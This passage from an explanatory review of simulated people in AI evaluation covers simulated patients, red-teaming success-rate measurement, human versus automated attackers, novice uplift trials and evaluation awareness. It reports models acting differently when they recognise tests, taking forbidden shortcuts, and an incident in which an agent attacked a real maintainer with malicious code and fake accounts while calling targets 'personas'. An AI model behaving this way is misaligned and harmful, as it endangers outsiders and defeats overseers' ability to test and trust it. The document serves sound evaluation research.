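Two published sets of patient personas reached about 40 percent. Larger models weren't reliably more varied, and none of the 52 combinations of model and settings tested exceeded 57 percent.

Using real profiles only partly solves the problem. The simulator still tended to make mild symptoms sound worse. When a profile said a symptom occurred on "several days", human raters scored it too high in 75 percent of cases. A symptom profile also doesn't describe how the person talks or reacts to a bad reply. And real profiles require data, which is least likely to have been collected for the groups that researchers know least about.

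### What clinicians can judge

Mental health professionals can be good at telling which of two simulated patients is more lifelike. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 depression simulators with conversations in which people had discussed or acted out depression. The human patients averaged 18 words per message, and the simulated ones averaged 64 to 319. The simulated patients also recovered implausibly fast. By about the third turn, most of their messages had moved beyond describing the problem, while more than 40 percent of human patients were still describing it after 16 turns.

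The researchers ranked the simulators by these differences. They then showed 20 mental health professionals pairs of simulated conversations and asked which was closer to how a real patient would communicate. The majority's choice matched the ranking in 92 percent of cases. This was a fairly easy test, since the simulators in each pair were at least four places apart in the ranking. The professionals also agreed with one another only moderately. The human conversations came from crowdworkers and actors, so a high score doesn't show that a simulator closely resembles patients in treatment.

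Reading cases one at a time doesn't show whether the whole set resembles a population. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models answer a shorter version of the same depression questionnaire as members of 120 demographic groups, 28,800 times in all. The cases with elevated scores made clinical sense individually, since 97.3 percent of them included low mood or a loss of interest, at least one of which is required for a diagnosis of depression.

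As a group, the simulated people did not match the real population. Among cisgender personas, 18.2 percent scored high enough to suggest treatment, compared with 7.5 percent of American adults. But none of those 14,400 personas had severe depression, when about 85 should have. The scores clustered in the middle of the range. About a third of simulated patients also changed severity category when Keough ran the same prompt twice.

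Part of this comes from the design. Keough points out that 30 answers to one description can't be expected to vary as much as answers from 30 different people. Depression has also become more common since most of the survey data were collected, but average scores remained too high when he used the newest survey. Developers who generate patients from short demographic descriptions will face the same problem.

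Some faults appear only when the same system also talks to real people. Mohammadi and colleagues tested two AI interviewing systems, one simple and one with notes and clinical reference tools, on simulated patients and then on 101 adult volunteers in Iran. The more elaborate system did better with both groups. It ranked the correct diagnosis first for 60.5 percent of 81 simulated patients, compared with 51.9 percent for the simple system.

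However, every simulated patient had a diagnosis to find, so testing on them could not have revealed a tendency to find illness where experts didn't. Two psychologists read the volunteers' transcripts and concluded that 58 of the 101 didn't support a diagnosis. Given the same 58 transcripts, the simple system still proposed a diagnosis for 31 and the elaborate one for 19. These figures may differ in a clinic, because the volunteers had chosen to take part and the psychologists judged only what the AI had elicited.

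### Bad replies and simulated decline

Tests with simulated users who have delusions or suicidal thoughts record both what the chatbot wrote and what happened to the simulated patient afterward. These two results need to be considered separately.

In some of Steenstra and colleagues' sessions, a simulated patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine, and the Character.AI chatbot discussed how to move around the mine instead of asking about the person. In another exchange, it accepted that the patient's mind was a machine for producing pain, and it later echoed a patient's belief that they were worthless. The character that gave these replies had already taken part in more than 91 million conversations. Steenstra and colleagues argue that simulated patients don't need to be perfectly realistic for this purpose, because a chatbot that reinforces a simulated delusion can presumably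 reinforce a real one.

That is a good argument about the chatbot if a person could plausibly have sent the same messages. But one reviewer thought some sessions sounded like two AIs stuck in a loop, and a real patient might have changed the subject or closed the app much earlier.

The argument doesn't apply to the patient's decline. After the session about worthlessness, a language model generated the simulated patient's suicide from a persona, a transcript and a set of hopelessness scores, within a framework that already linked hopelessness to suicide. The result illustrates the designers' theory of how bad therapy does harm, but it can't be evidence for that theory. Steenstra and colleagues call the harm a proxy measure and the framework a pre-clinical tool that can't prove a system safe for people.

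*SimAI* uses a more detailed psychological model, but its results have the same limit. It represents a patient as a network of causes. For example, anxiety might lead someone to avoid talking about their problems, which isolates them further and makes them more anxious. During training, a second model tries to reconstruct the network from the patient's conversation, and the simulator learns to write conversations that make this easier. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated their authenticity 4.60 out of 5 on average.

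The researchers then ran long conversations between 42 of these simulated users and three chatbots, looking for replies that encouraged delusions or other harmful thinking. GPT-4o had the worst risk score, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best, and Gemini 3 Pro was in between. The failures resembled those that psychologists had found when they played vulnerable users themselves, which gives the method some support. But *SimAI* states that its safety estimates depend on how valid and varied the simulated users are. It cautions that high ratings from professionals don't establish that the network matches what drives a real patient. Success at reconstructing the network doesn't establish this either, because it only compares the simulated patient with the network it was built from.

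### Adults posing as teenagers

In the best-known tests of chatbot safety for children, adults pose as the children. Vilcarino (2025) reported for Education Week that more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses were harmful in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test with three invented 13-year-olds. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then detailed, personalized advice anyway (PBS, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, 2025).

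This shows that ChatGPT could fail in these ways at the time, but not how often teenagers received such advice. The researchers chose prompts about dangerous things, and a different set could have produced a very different percentage.

Common Sense Media, a research and advocacy group focused on young people and technology, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab to test AI chatbots. The tests covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and lasted four months, according to Klein's *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025). Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) finds that the chatbots have improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, but are unsafe across the wider range of conditions, from ongoing anxiety to acute crises. The chatbots also did much worse in longer conversations, Harrison Dupré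 reports in *Fundamentally Unsafe*.

A follow-up, Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), covers five apps built for therapy, with more than 3,100 exchanges about 13 conditions. It concludes that the apps were often no safer than general chatbots, and rates one of the most popular an "unacceptable" risk.

Testers can use an account registered to a teenager to check protections that depend on the user's stated age, but they can't as easily check whether a chatbot would recognize a real teenager from the way they write. Specialists posing as teenagers also know which warning signs a good clinician would look for, and may make them more obvious than a 14-year-old would. Or they may overestimate how openly teenagers talk about such things.

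The students who faked injuries so well were pretending to be other students, so their success offers limited reassurance about adults imitating children. Adults differ much more from the people they are imitating, and people often get it wrong when they imagine themselves in another group. Researchers could measure the difference without putting anyone at risk by asking teenagers, and adult testers posing as teenagers, to write to a chatbot about an ordinary bad day at school. The chatbot would not reply, and the researchers would check whether blinded readers or a classifier could tell the two groups apart.

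### Fraud victims

The ethical dilemma is less severe for some kinds of fraud, because researchers can study the decision without causing the loss. Someone who clicks a link in a fake scam email can land on a harmless page. In a 2025 study of this kind, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen sent phishing emails written by AI to 108 older volunteers. The emails deceived about 11 percent of them. With a sample that small, the true rate for similar volunteers could be from about 6 to 18 percent, and people who have agreed to join a study may be more or less wary than usual.

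A simulated victim could be harder or easier to fool than a real one. Language models are trained on many warnings about scams, so one playing an 80-year-old might spot a fake email that many 80-year-olds would miss. But simulated people have also been far too receptive to sales pitches and to a sentence repeated many times. Sending the same emails to simulated people and real volunteers would show which tendency is stronger, and whether the two groups fall for the same messages.

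Such a comparison would cover only the decision to click. In a romance or investment scam, the fraudster spends weeks winning the victim's trust, and the victim's attachment is part of the harm. Refunding the money afterward wouldn't undo the betrayal, so researchers have more reason to start with simulated victims for these scams, but less opportunity to check how realistic those victims are.

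## Do scripted and automated red teamers find what human attackers find?

A simulated attacker can be useful without resembling anyone, whereas a simulated victim has to resemble the people who might be harmed. If a program breaks into a system in a way that no person has thought of, it has still found a real weakness. Resemblance matters more when evaluators want to know how often real attackers will succeed, or how much an untrained person could do with a chatbot's help.

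### Whom each red teamer represents

A fixed list of prompts represents someone who copies attacks that worked elsewhere and gives up when they fail. A program that reads each refusal and tries again represents a more persistent attacker, and its designers decide how many attempts to allow. Hired experts represent skilled attackers, though usually with a deadline. A crowd covers a range of skill. An ordinary user can cause a failure without attacking at all, and a list of attacks may contain nothing like the message that caused it.

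Developers have used both people and programs to red-team models for years. In studies published in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers attack language models, and Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the move to automation to the cost of human red teaming. Early automated attackers either followed written instructions or were trained on a narrow set of goals.

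*Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes a public game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password, with different defenses at each level. Its statistical model treats each player as a random draw from the population of attackers. This assumption is reasonable if future attackers resemble people who enjoy such games, but a criminal with money at stake may be more patient. The paper calls high-quality red teaming the gold standard, but notes that automated attackers struggle to produce varied attacks.

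### What a success rate measures

Red teamers usually report an attack success rate. Despite the name, it is often not the share of attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it is the share of goals the attacker reached, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

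1 − (1 − p)^k

One published paper compared its own attack method with a rival method. It gave its own method 392 tries per request, counted only one final answer from the rival, and reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success on each try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The paper's method may be better, but those figures can't show it because the two methods didn't get the same number of tries.

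Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often an attacker can succeed just by repeating a request. They sent 160 unaltered requests, 50 times each, to Llama 2 7B, an old model that had seemed one of the safest in an earlier study. They used a setting that makes the answers very random. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in the earlier study had reached 88 percent with about as many tries, though the two studies used different judges.

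The number of tries can also change which system looks safer. Suppose two chatbots each comply with 20 of 100 harmful requests on the first try, so a test that sends each request once would rate them equally safe. Chatbot A always complies with the same 20 requests and never with the rest, while chatbot B has a 20 percent chance of complying with any request each time it is sent. After ten tries per request, an attacker would succeed with 20 requests on A and about 89 on B.

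Success rates also depend on what the attacker asks for. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten of the 160 requests, which were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. Only one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such a list may mostly mean that a chatbot answers harmless questions.

Then there is the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

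(share of successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

In one example from the paper, attackers actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80 percent of the replies from each system correctly. On the first system, the judge catches 90 percent of successes and counts 30 percent of failures as successes, for a measured success rate of 60 percent. On the second, it catches 76 percent of successes and counts 16 percent of failures as successes, for a measured rate of 46 percent, so the 14-point difference between the systems comes entirely from the judge's errors.

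### A crowd against a program

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of human and automated attackers. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses. Some were designed to stop users from getting forbidden answers, and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

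The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition, with a first prize of $8,000. The automated attacker was a search program in which a language model kept revising its attacks in light of the results. Both attempted 29 of the same scenarios, which combined various AI models and defenses:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| Fixed attack, written in advance | 0% |
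| Search program, up to 800 queries | 69% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| All participants together | 100% |

The crowd's perfect score partly reflects its size. A scenario counted as broken if any of what could be hundreds of participants succeeded, while the program had only one run at each. The best individual beat the program by about two scenarios, and the program beat the other two people who attempted all 29. The crowd's score is therefore little help in choosing between the program and one hired expert. But a popular product does face a crowd, and in nearly a third of the scenarios the program missed a weakness that somebody found.

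The fixed attack did much worse, and it could also hide differences between defenses. On a larger set of tasks, it never succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro when the model was defended by PIGuard or MELON. The search program succeeded 71 percent of the time against PIGuard and 89 percent against MELON.

The competition also shows how much a success rate can depend on the attackers' incentives. In one challenge, 28.8 percent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defense and 43.7 percent succeeded with one. The defense probably didn't make the model that much more vulnerable. Participants could choose which challenges to attempt, and the scoring rewarded short attacks, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of their attacks.

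Automated attackers have since improved. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it attack a varied group of models that were learning to resist it, using about as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of that type. Wallace and colleagues then had it attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a late-2025 prompt injection competition. GPT-Red substantially outperformed the human competitors, while GPT-5.5, an ordinary model given a single try, did about as well as they did.

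This comparison gave GPT-Red some advantages. It could test attacks on the target before submitting one, and it had trained against a series of OpenAI's models, which few outside attackers could match. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people might find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. The comparison gave people no opportunity to do so because its scenarios were fixed in advance.

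When OpenAI replayed the human competitors' attacks against GPT-5.6, none of them worked, but GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4 percent of its attempts. A developer who tested only with the old human attacks would have seen a perfect score, even though real attackers would write new ones. The 4 percent is also hard to interpret. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, which probably lowered the rate, but the test left out the other protections in OpenAI's products, which would have stopped some attacks.

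GPT-Red has also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its assigned goals, including canceling another customer's order.

### Does it matter who the red teamers are?

More attempts don't necessarily produce more kinds of attack. In OpenAI's early trials, an attacker trained against a single model tended to settle into a narrow set of strategies. Training against several models, each robust to different attacks, produced more variety. Variety comes more naturally to human crowds, but they differ mostly in skill. Nasr and colleagues warn that inexperienced people may make most of the submissions in an open competition, so the attackers' average success rate can make a system look safer than it would be against an expert.

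*PersonaTeaming* (2025) tries to make test prompts more varied by using a program to rewrite them to suit a persona. Its "red-teaming expert" personas include a professional background and habits of behavior, while its "regular AI user" personas focus more on identity and personal history. A second *PersonaTeaming* paper (2026) builds both types into a tool for developers and policymakers, who can choose a persona to match their intended audience or have the program generate one.

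Personas may well make the prompts more varied, but more varied prompts won't necessarily find the failures that a particular group would run into. Simulated users often become stereotypes when developers give them demographic labels, and simulated red teamers could too. A nurse might notice a dangerous dose in an answer that a model playing a nurse would accept. To test the personas, researchers could have real and simulated nurses probe the same chatbot for the same length of time, then count how many of the real nurses' discoveries the simulated ones also made.

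### Can a model stand in for a novice?

AI developers worry about some untrained people who aren't skilled at attacking chatbots but might use one to help make a weapon. Red teaming can show that a chatbot provides dangerous information, but these people might have found it with a search engine, or might be unable to use it.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore propose measuring uplift, the increase in what people can do when they have AI as well as ordinary tools:

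U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

The ratio of people's success with AI to their success without it is 1 if the AI made no difference. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible. They also ask researchers to test the AI alone. They note that red-team reports rarely include a comparison group without AI, so readers can't tell what the model added.

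An ordinary benchmark tests the AI alone. If its score matched that of novices using the same AI, developers could skip testing the novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. AI access raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

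The models' own scores predicted the novices' scores poorly. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 percent, while novices using them scored 25.3 percent. On a test about human pathogens, the two scores were almost identical. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions, the novices did better, scoring 27.8 percent, while the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. Only ten people took the written tests, and some participants had experience evaluating language models, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in using chatbots.

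Laboratory work is a harder test of AI assistance than written benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters off. They had eight weeks to complete tasks chosen to represent the skills a dangerous project would need. Although such models were already outperforming experts on written biology benchmarks, only 5.2 percent of participants with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

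The AI may still have helped. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the group with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but it makes a fivefold increase unlikely for those models and novices.

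Many people attributed the result to a lack of hands-on skill. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice was also to blame. They reread the conversations and lab notebooks for one task that began with a planning step on the computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the participants with AI as requesting the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

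Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, so a new trial might find more uplift. The 2025 models also did worse when people wrote poor prompts. A benchmark with clear, complete questions would not reveal that problem, much as written medical cases don't test what happens when patients forget to mention symptoms.

### Novices playing attackers

The people in uplift trials are also stand-ins for real attackers. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with little relevant training to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Each read about a page on the attacker's life and motives and planned from that person's point of view. Some used an unreleased Amazon model, some used only the internet, and others started without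 the model and revised their plans with it the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

The model gave expert-level instruction in all four areas by the study's criteria, but it produced what Gupta and colleagues considered material uplift in only one. Judging the model's answers alone would therefore have flagged three areas where the plans did not improve enough to meet the study's threshold. Amazon then changed the model, and in a repeat test it no longer exceeded the threshold. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions. A volunteer working from a page of biography may also give up sooner than someone who wants to hurt people.

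Even a trial with human participants can lack a necessary comparison with people working without AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study of 20 people, ten using the new Beam model and ten using an existing model, Kimi K3. The report acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, yet concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". That conclusion doesn't follow, because everyone in the study had AI, so it could at most show that one model was more helpful than the other. With only ten people in each group, it could also have missed a large difference between the models.

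Even a good trial with novices provides little evidence about other attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that a lone novice may gain information but still lack the skill to use it, while an organized group can divide the work and an insider can get around security checks. It recommends separate estimates for each kind of user and warns against directly comparing results from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that outsiders can't replicate Anthropic's uplift trials with experts, and that a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is in a trial. Participants would then get less help than a real attacker might.

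## What happens when the system under test recognizes a simulated person?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it. A chatbot that notices signs of a test in its simulated user's messages may reply differently than it would to a customer, so evaluators can't count on it to behave the same way in the same situation outside the test. A car, by contrast, will perform in a crash on the road as it did in the same crash in the laboratory, even if its maker tuned it to do well in the official test.

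Car emissions testing provides the engineering precedent. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. These tests run a car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The software identified them from signals such as speed, steering position and how long the engine had been running, and ran the emissions controls at full strength only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

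Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, so there may be no separate code for an inspector to find.

### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to find out whether a model recognizes a test is to ask it. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It identified traditional evaluations, such as the programming test SWE-Bench, almost 100 percent of the time, and mistook 5.4 percent of real conversations for evaluations. Evaluators need both figures, because a model that labeled every conversation an evaluation would score 100 percent on the first.

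Asking a model about a scenario may make it suspect a test when it otherwise would not have. Researchers can instead read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but the two methods can give very different results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would attack outsiders during a cybersecurity exercise. In its reasoning, Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2 percent of runs. When asked afterward what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45 percent of the time.

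Models may not write down everything that affects their behavior. According to Forkast, the testing organization Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for an early version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or recognized as many but mentioned them less often.

Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, can reveal awareness of being evaluated that the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic has used them on transcripts from its automated audits. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that signs of awareness seem connected to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the company's latest system card, the safety report it publishes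 with a model. Mythos 5.2 had scores of 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

The remaining method is to run the same test with stronger and weaker signs that it is a test, and compare the model's behavior. Of the four methods, only this one directly measures whether recognition changes behavior.

### Recognition and its effect

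Evaluation awareness can be serious enough to stop an evaluation from reaching a conclusion. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, notes that Apollo gave it as a reason why it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. But a model may suspect a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway. If it recognizes a share q of test conversations, the measured failure rate is

q × f_r + (1 − q) × f_u

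where f_r is its failure rate when it recognizes the test and f_u its failure rate when it doesn't. Suppose a chatbot recognizes 40 percent of its simulated users and fails 1 percent of those, but fails 5 percent of the others. The test will show a failure rate of 3.4 percent. If the chatbot never suspects real users of being simulated, its failure rate with them will be 5 percent. If f_r and f_u were equal, recognition would do no harm to the estimate.

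Evaluators can't estimate the two rates just by sorting transcripts by whether the model mentioned a test. A user who makes an outlandish request is more likely to look staged and also more likely to be refused, so a low failure rate in those conversations may not be caused by recognition. Evaluators have to change the model's awareness of the test while keeping the request the same.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, dropping from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap, so its good results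 on obvious traps may be weak evidence of its honesty elsewhere. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Apollo has also directly changed models' awareness of being evaluated. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduced it. Rates of awareness had risen from 1 or 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in experimental models.

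Recognition doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar situations in real use, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models studied did worse in the evaluations than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified what the evaluation was measuring. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective substantially changed its success rate, and telling it an incorrect one changed the rate in the opposite direction.

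This may help explain the result with Fable 5.2, since the added line hinted at the objective by mentioning that the benchmark measured behavior. It also suggests that lifelike messages aren't enough to hide the purpose of a test. A simulated teenager could write exactly like a 14-year-old, but if it starts by asking how to hide an eating disorder from a doctor, the chatbot may still work out what the evaluators want to know.

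### A real person mistaken for a simulated one

In July 2026, a model made the opposite mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running exercises in which a model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the models' cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but nobody approved the code.

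Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers were not yet sure how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarizes replays in which Mythos 5 received evidence that it was dealing with a real person. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person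 and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary, while another model simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the outside world.

After the researchers added about four pieces of information about the maintainer, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, which is still alarming for such a plain instruction.

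The replays suggest that Mythos 5's claims about simulated people were more an excuse for the attack than its cause. A more convincing simulated maintainer would probably not have changed the result. Other models also attacked after acknowledging the harm. However, the discrepancy partly depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the discrepancy in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not in the other models they compared.

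Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models believed they were in a simulation without internet access because people had told them so, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

### What makes a person look simulated?

A chatbot might recognize simulated users by their polite, complete messages or by the unusually dramatic problems in many safety tests. Researchers can see these differences from real users when they compare many conversations, but that doesn't show which ones a chatbot notices in a single conversation.

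Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer show what one model counted as signs of a simulated person. All of these signs came from a real one:

| Reason for calling the maintainer simulated | Share of answers | A more ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The project has a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many programmers use one |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Real programmers often mention them |
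| The profile or project invites contributions | 49% | This is common in shared software |
| The maintainer approves their own changes within about a minute | 45% | People working with AI agents often do |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason that the models gave, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training which rewards finishing the task may encourage it.

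A designer who removed AI tools from simulated maintainers' profiles to make them seem more realistic would therefore make them less like this real maintainer. A model can also interpret the same clue in opposite ways. In one run, Mythos 5 took a website's security certificate as proof that the site was real, while in another it dismissed the certificate as part of the simulation.

### Why did newer models attack less?

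Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see how common such attacks were. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the share in which its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
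| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Recognition could bias these results in either direction. A model that recognizes that the outsider isn't real may attack more than it would in real use, because nobody can get hurt. If it also recognizes that the exercise tests alignment, it may attack less, because evaluators are checking its conduct.

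GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent is hard to interpret because the model might have held back from attacking a real person, although its attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behavior as important evidence, because models also mistake reality for simulation. They cite OpenAI, which found signs of this mistake in 0.76 percent of real traffic inside the company.

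The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret because those models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized the test. AISI's caution seems justified, since either explanation would account for fewer attacks in the test, but only better training would be expected to reduce attacks when the model doesn't suspect a test. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is not very reassuring either, because the model's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles to an attack rather than the harm it would do.

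### Replaying real conversations

One way to keep a model from recognizing a simulated user is to test it on messages written by real people. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studies a method of this kind that OpenAI now uses before releasing a model. Researchers take recent conversations from people who allow the company to use their data, remove identifying details, and delete the old model's reply. The new model writes a replacement, and automated checks look for undesirable behavior.

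GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1 percent of these replays as evaluations, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. Reasoning about tests and oversight was also about as common in the replays as in real use. OpenAI used the method to predict how often its models would show 20 kinds of undesirable behavior after release, and registered the predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance. The median error across all the models studied was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large.

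A developer could also replay a conversation with someone in crisis without putting that person at further risk, because the person never receives the new reply. But this also means that nobody learns how the person would have responded. OpenAI currently generates only one new reply per conversation, and says that simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments. That may be true of the behaviors it counted, but a single reply can't show dependence or a delusion building up over weeks.

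The method also misses rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and some very serious harms may be rarer than that. People may use a new model differently from the old one, and those who stopped using the old one won't appear in recent conversations. Outside evaluators usually can't see a company's conversations at all. When OpenAI applied the method to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with its own recent conversations.

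Replaying an agent's work is harder because the new model may take an action that the old one didn't, and someone has to supply the result. Letting it act on live systems could be dangerous, so OpenAI has another model invent the results. That model has a copy of the files from the original session, a database of past actions and their results, and permission to look things up without changing them. Another AI system tried to tell these replays from real sessions. The replays initially fooled it only 11.6 percent of the time, but with these resources the rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice something this system missed, so developers would have to repeat the check with each new model they test.

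## How can the bias of a simulated human be measured and corrected?

Evaluators can detect errors in a simulation in several ways. OpenAI, for example, had an AI system try to tell replayed sessions from real ones. Every method misses some errors, so evaluators need a combination. It makes sense to start with the cheapest, which doesn't require human participants.

### A detection procedure

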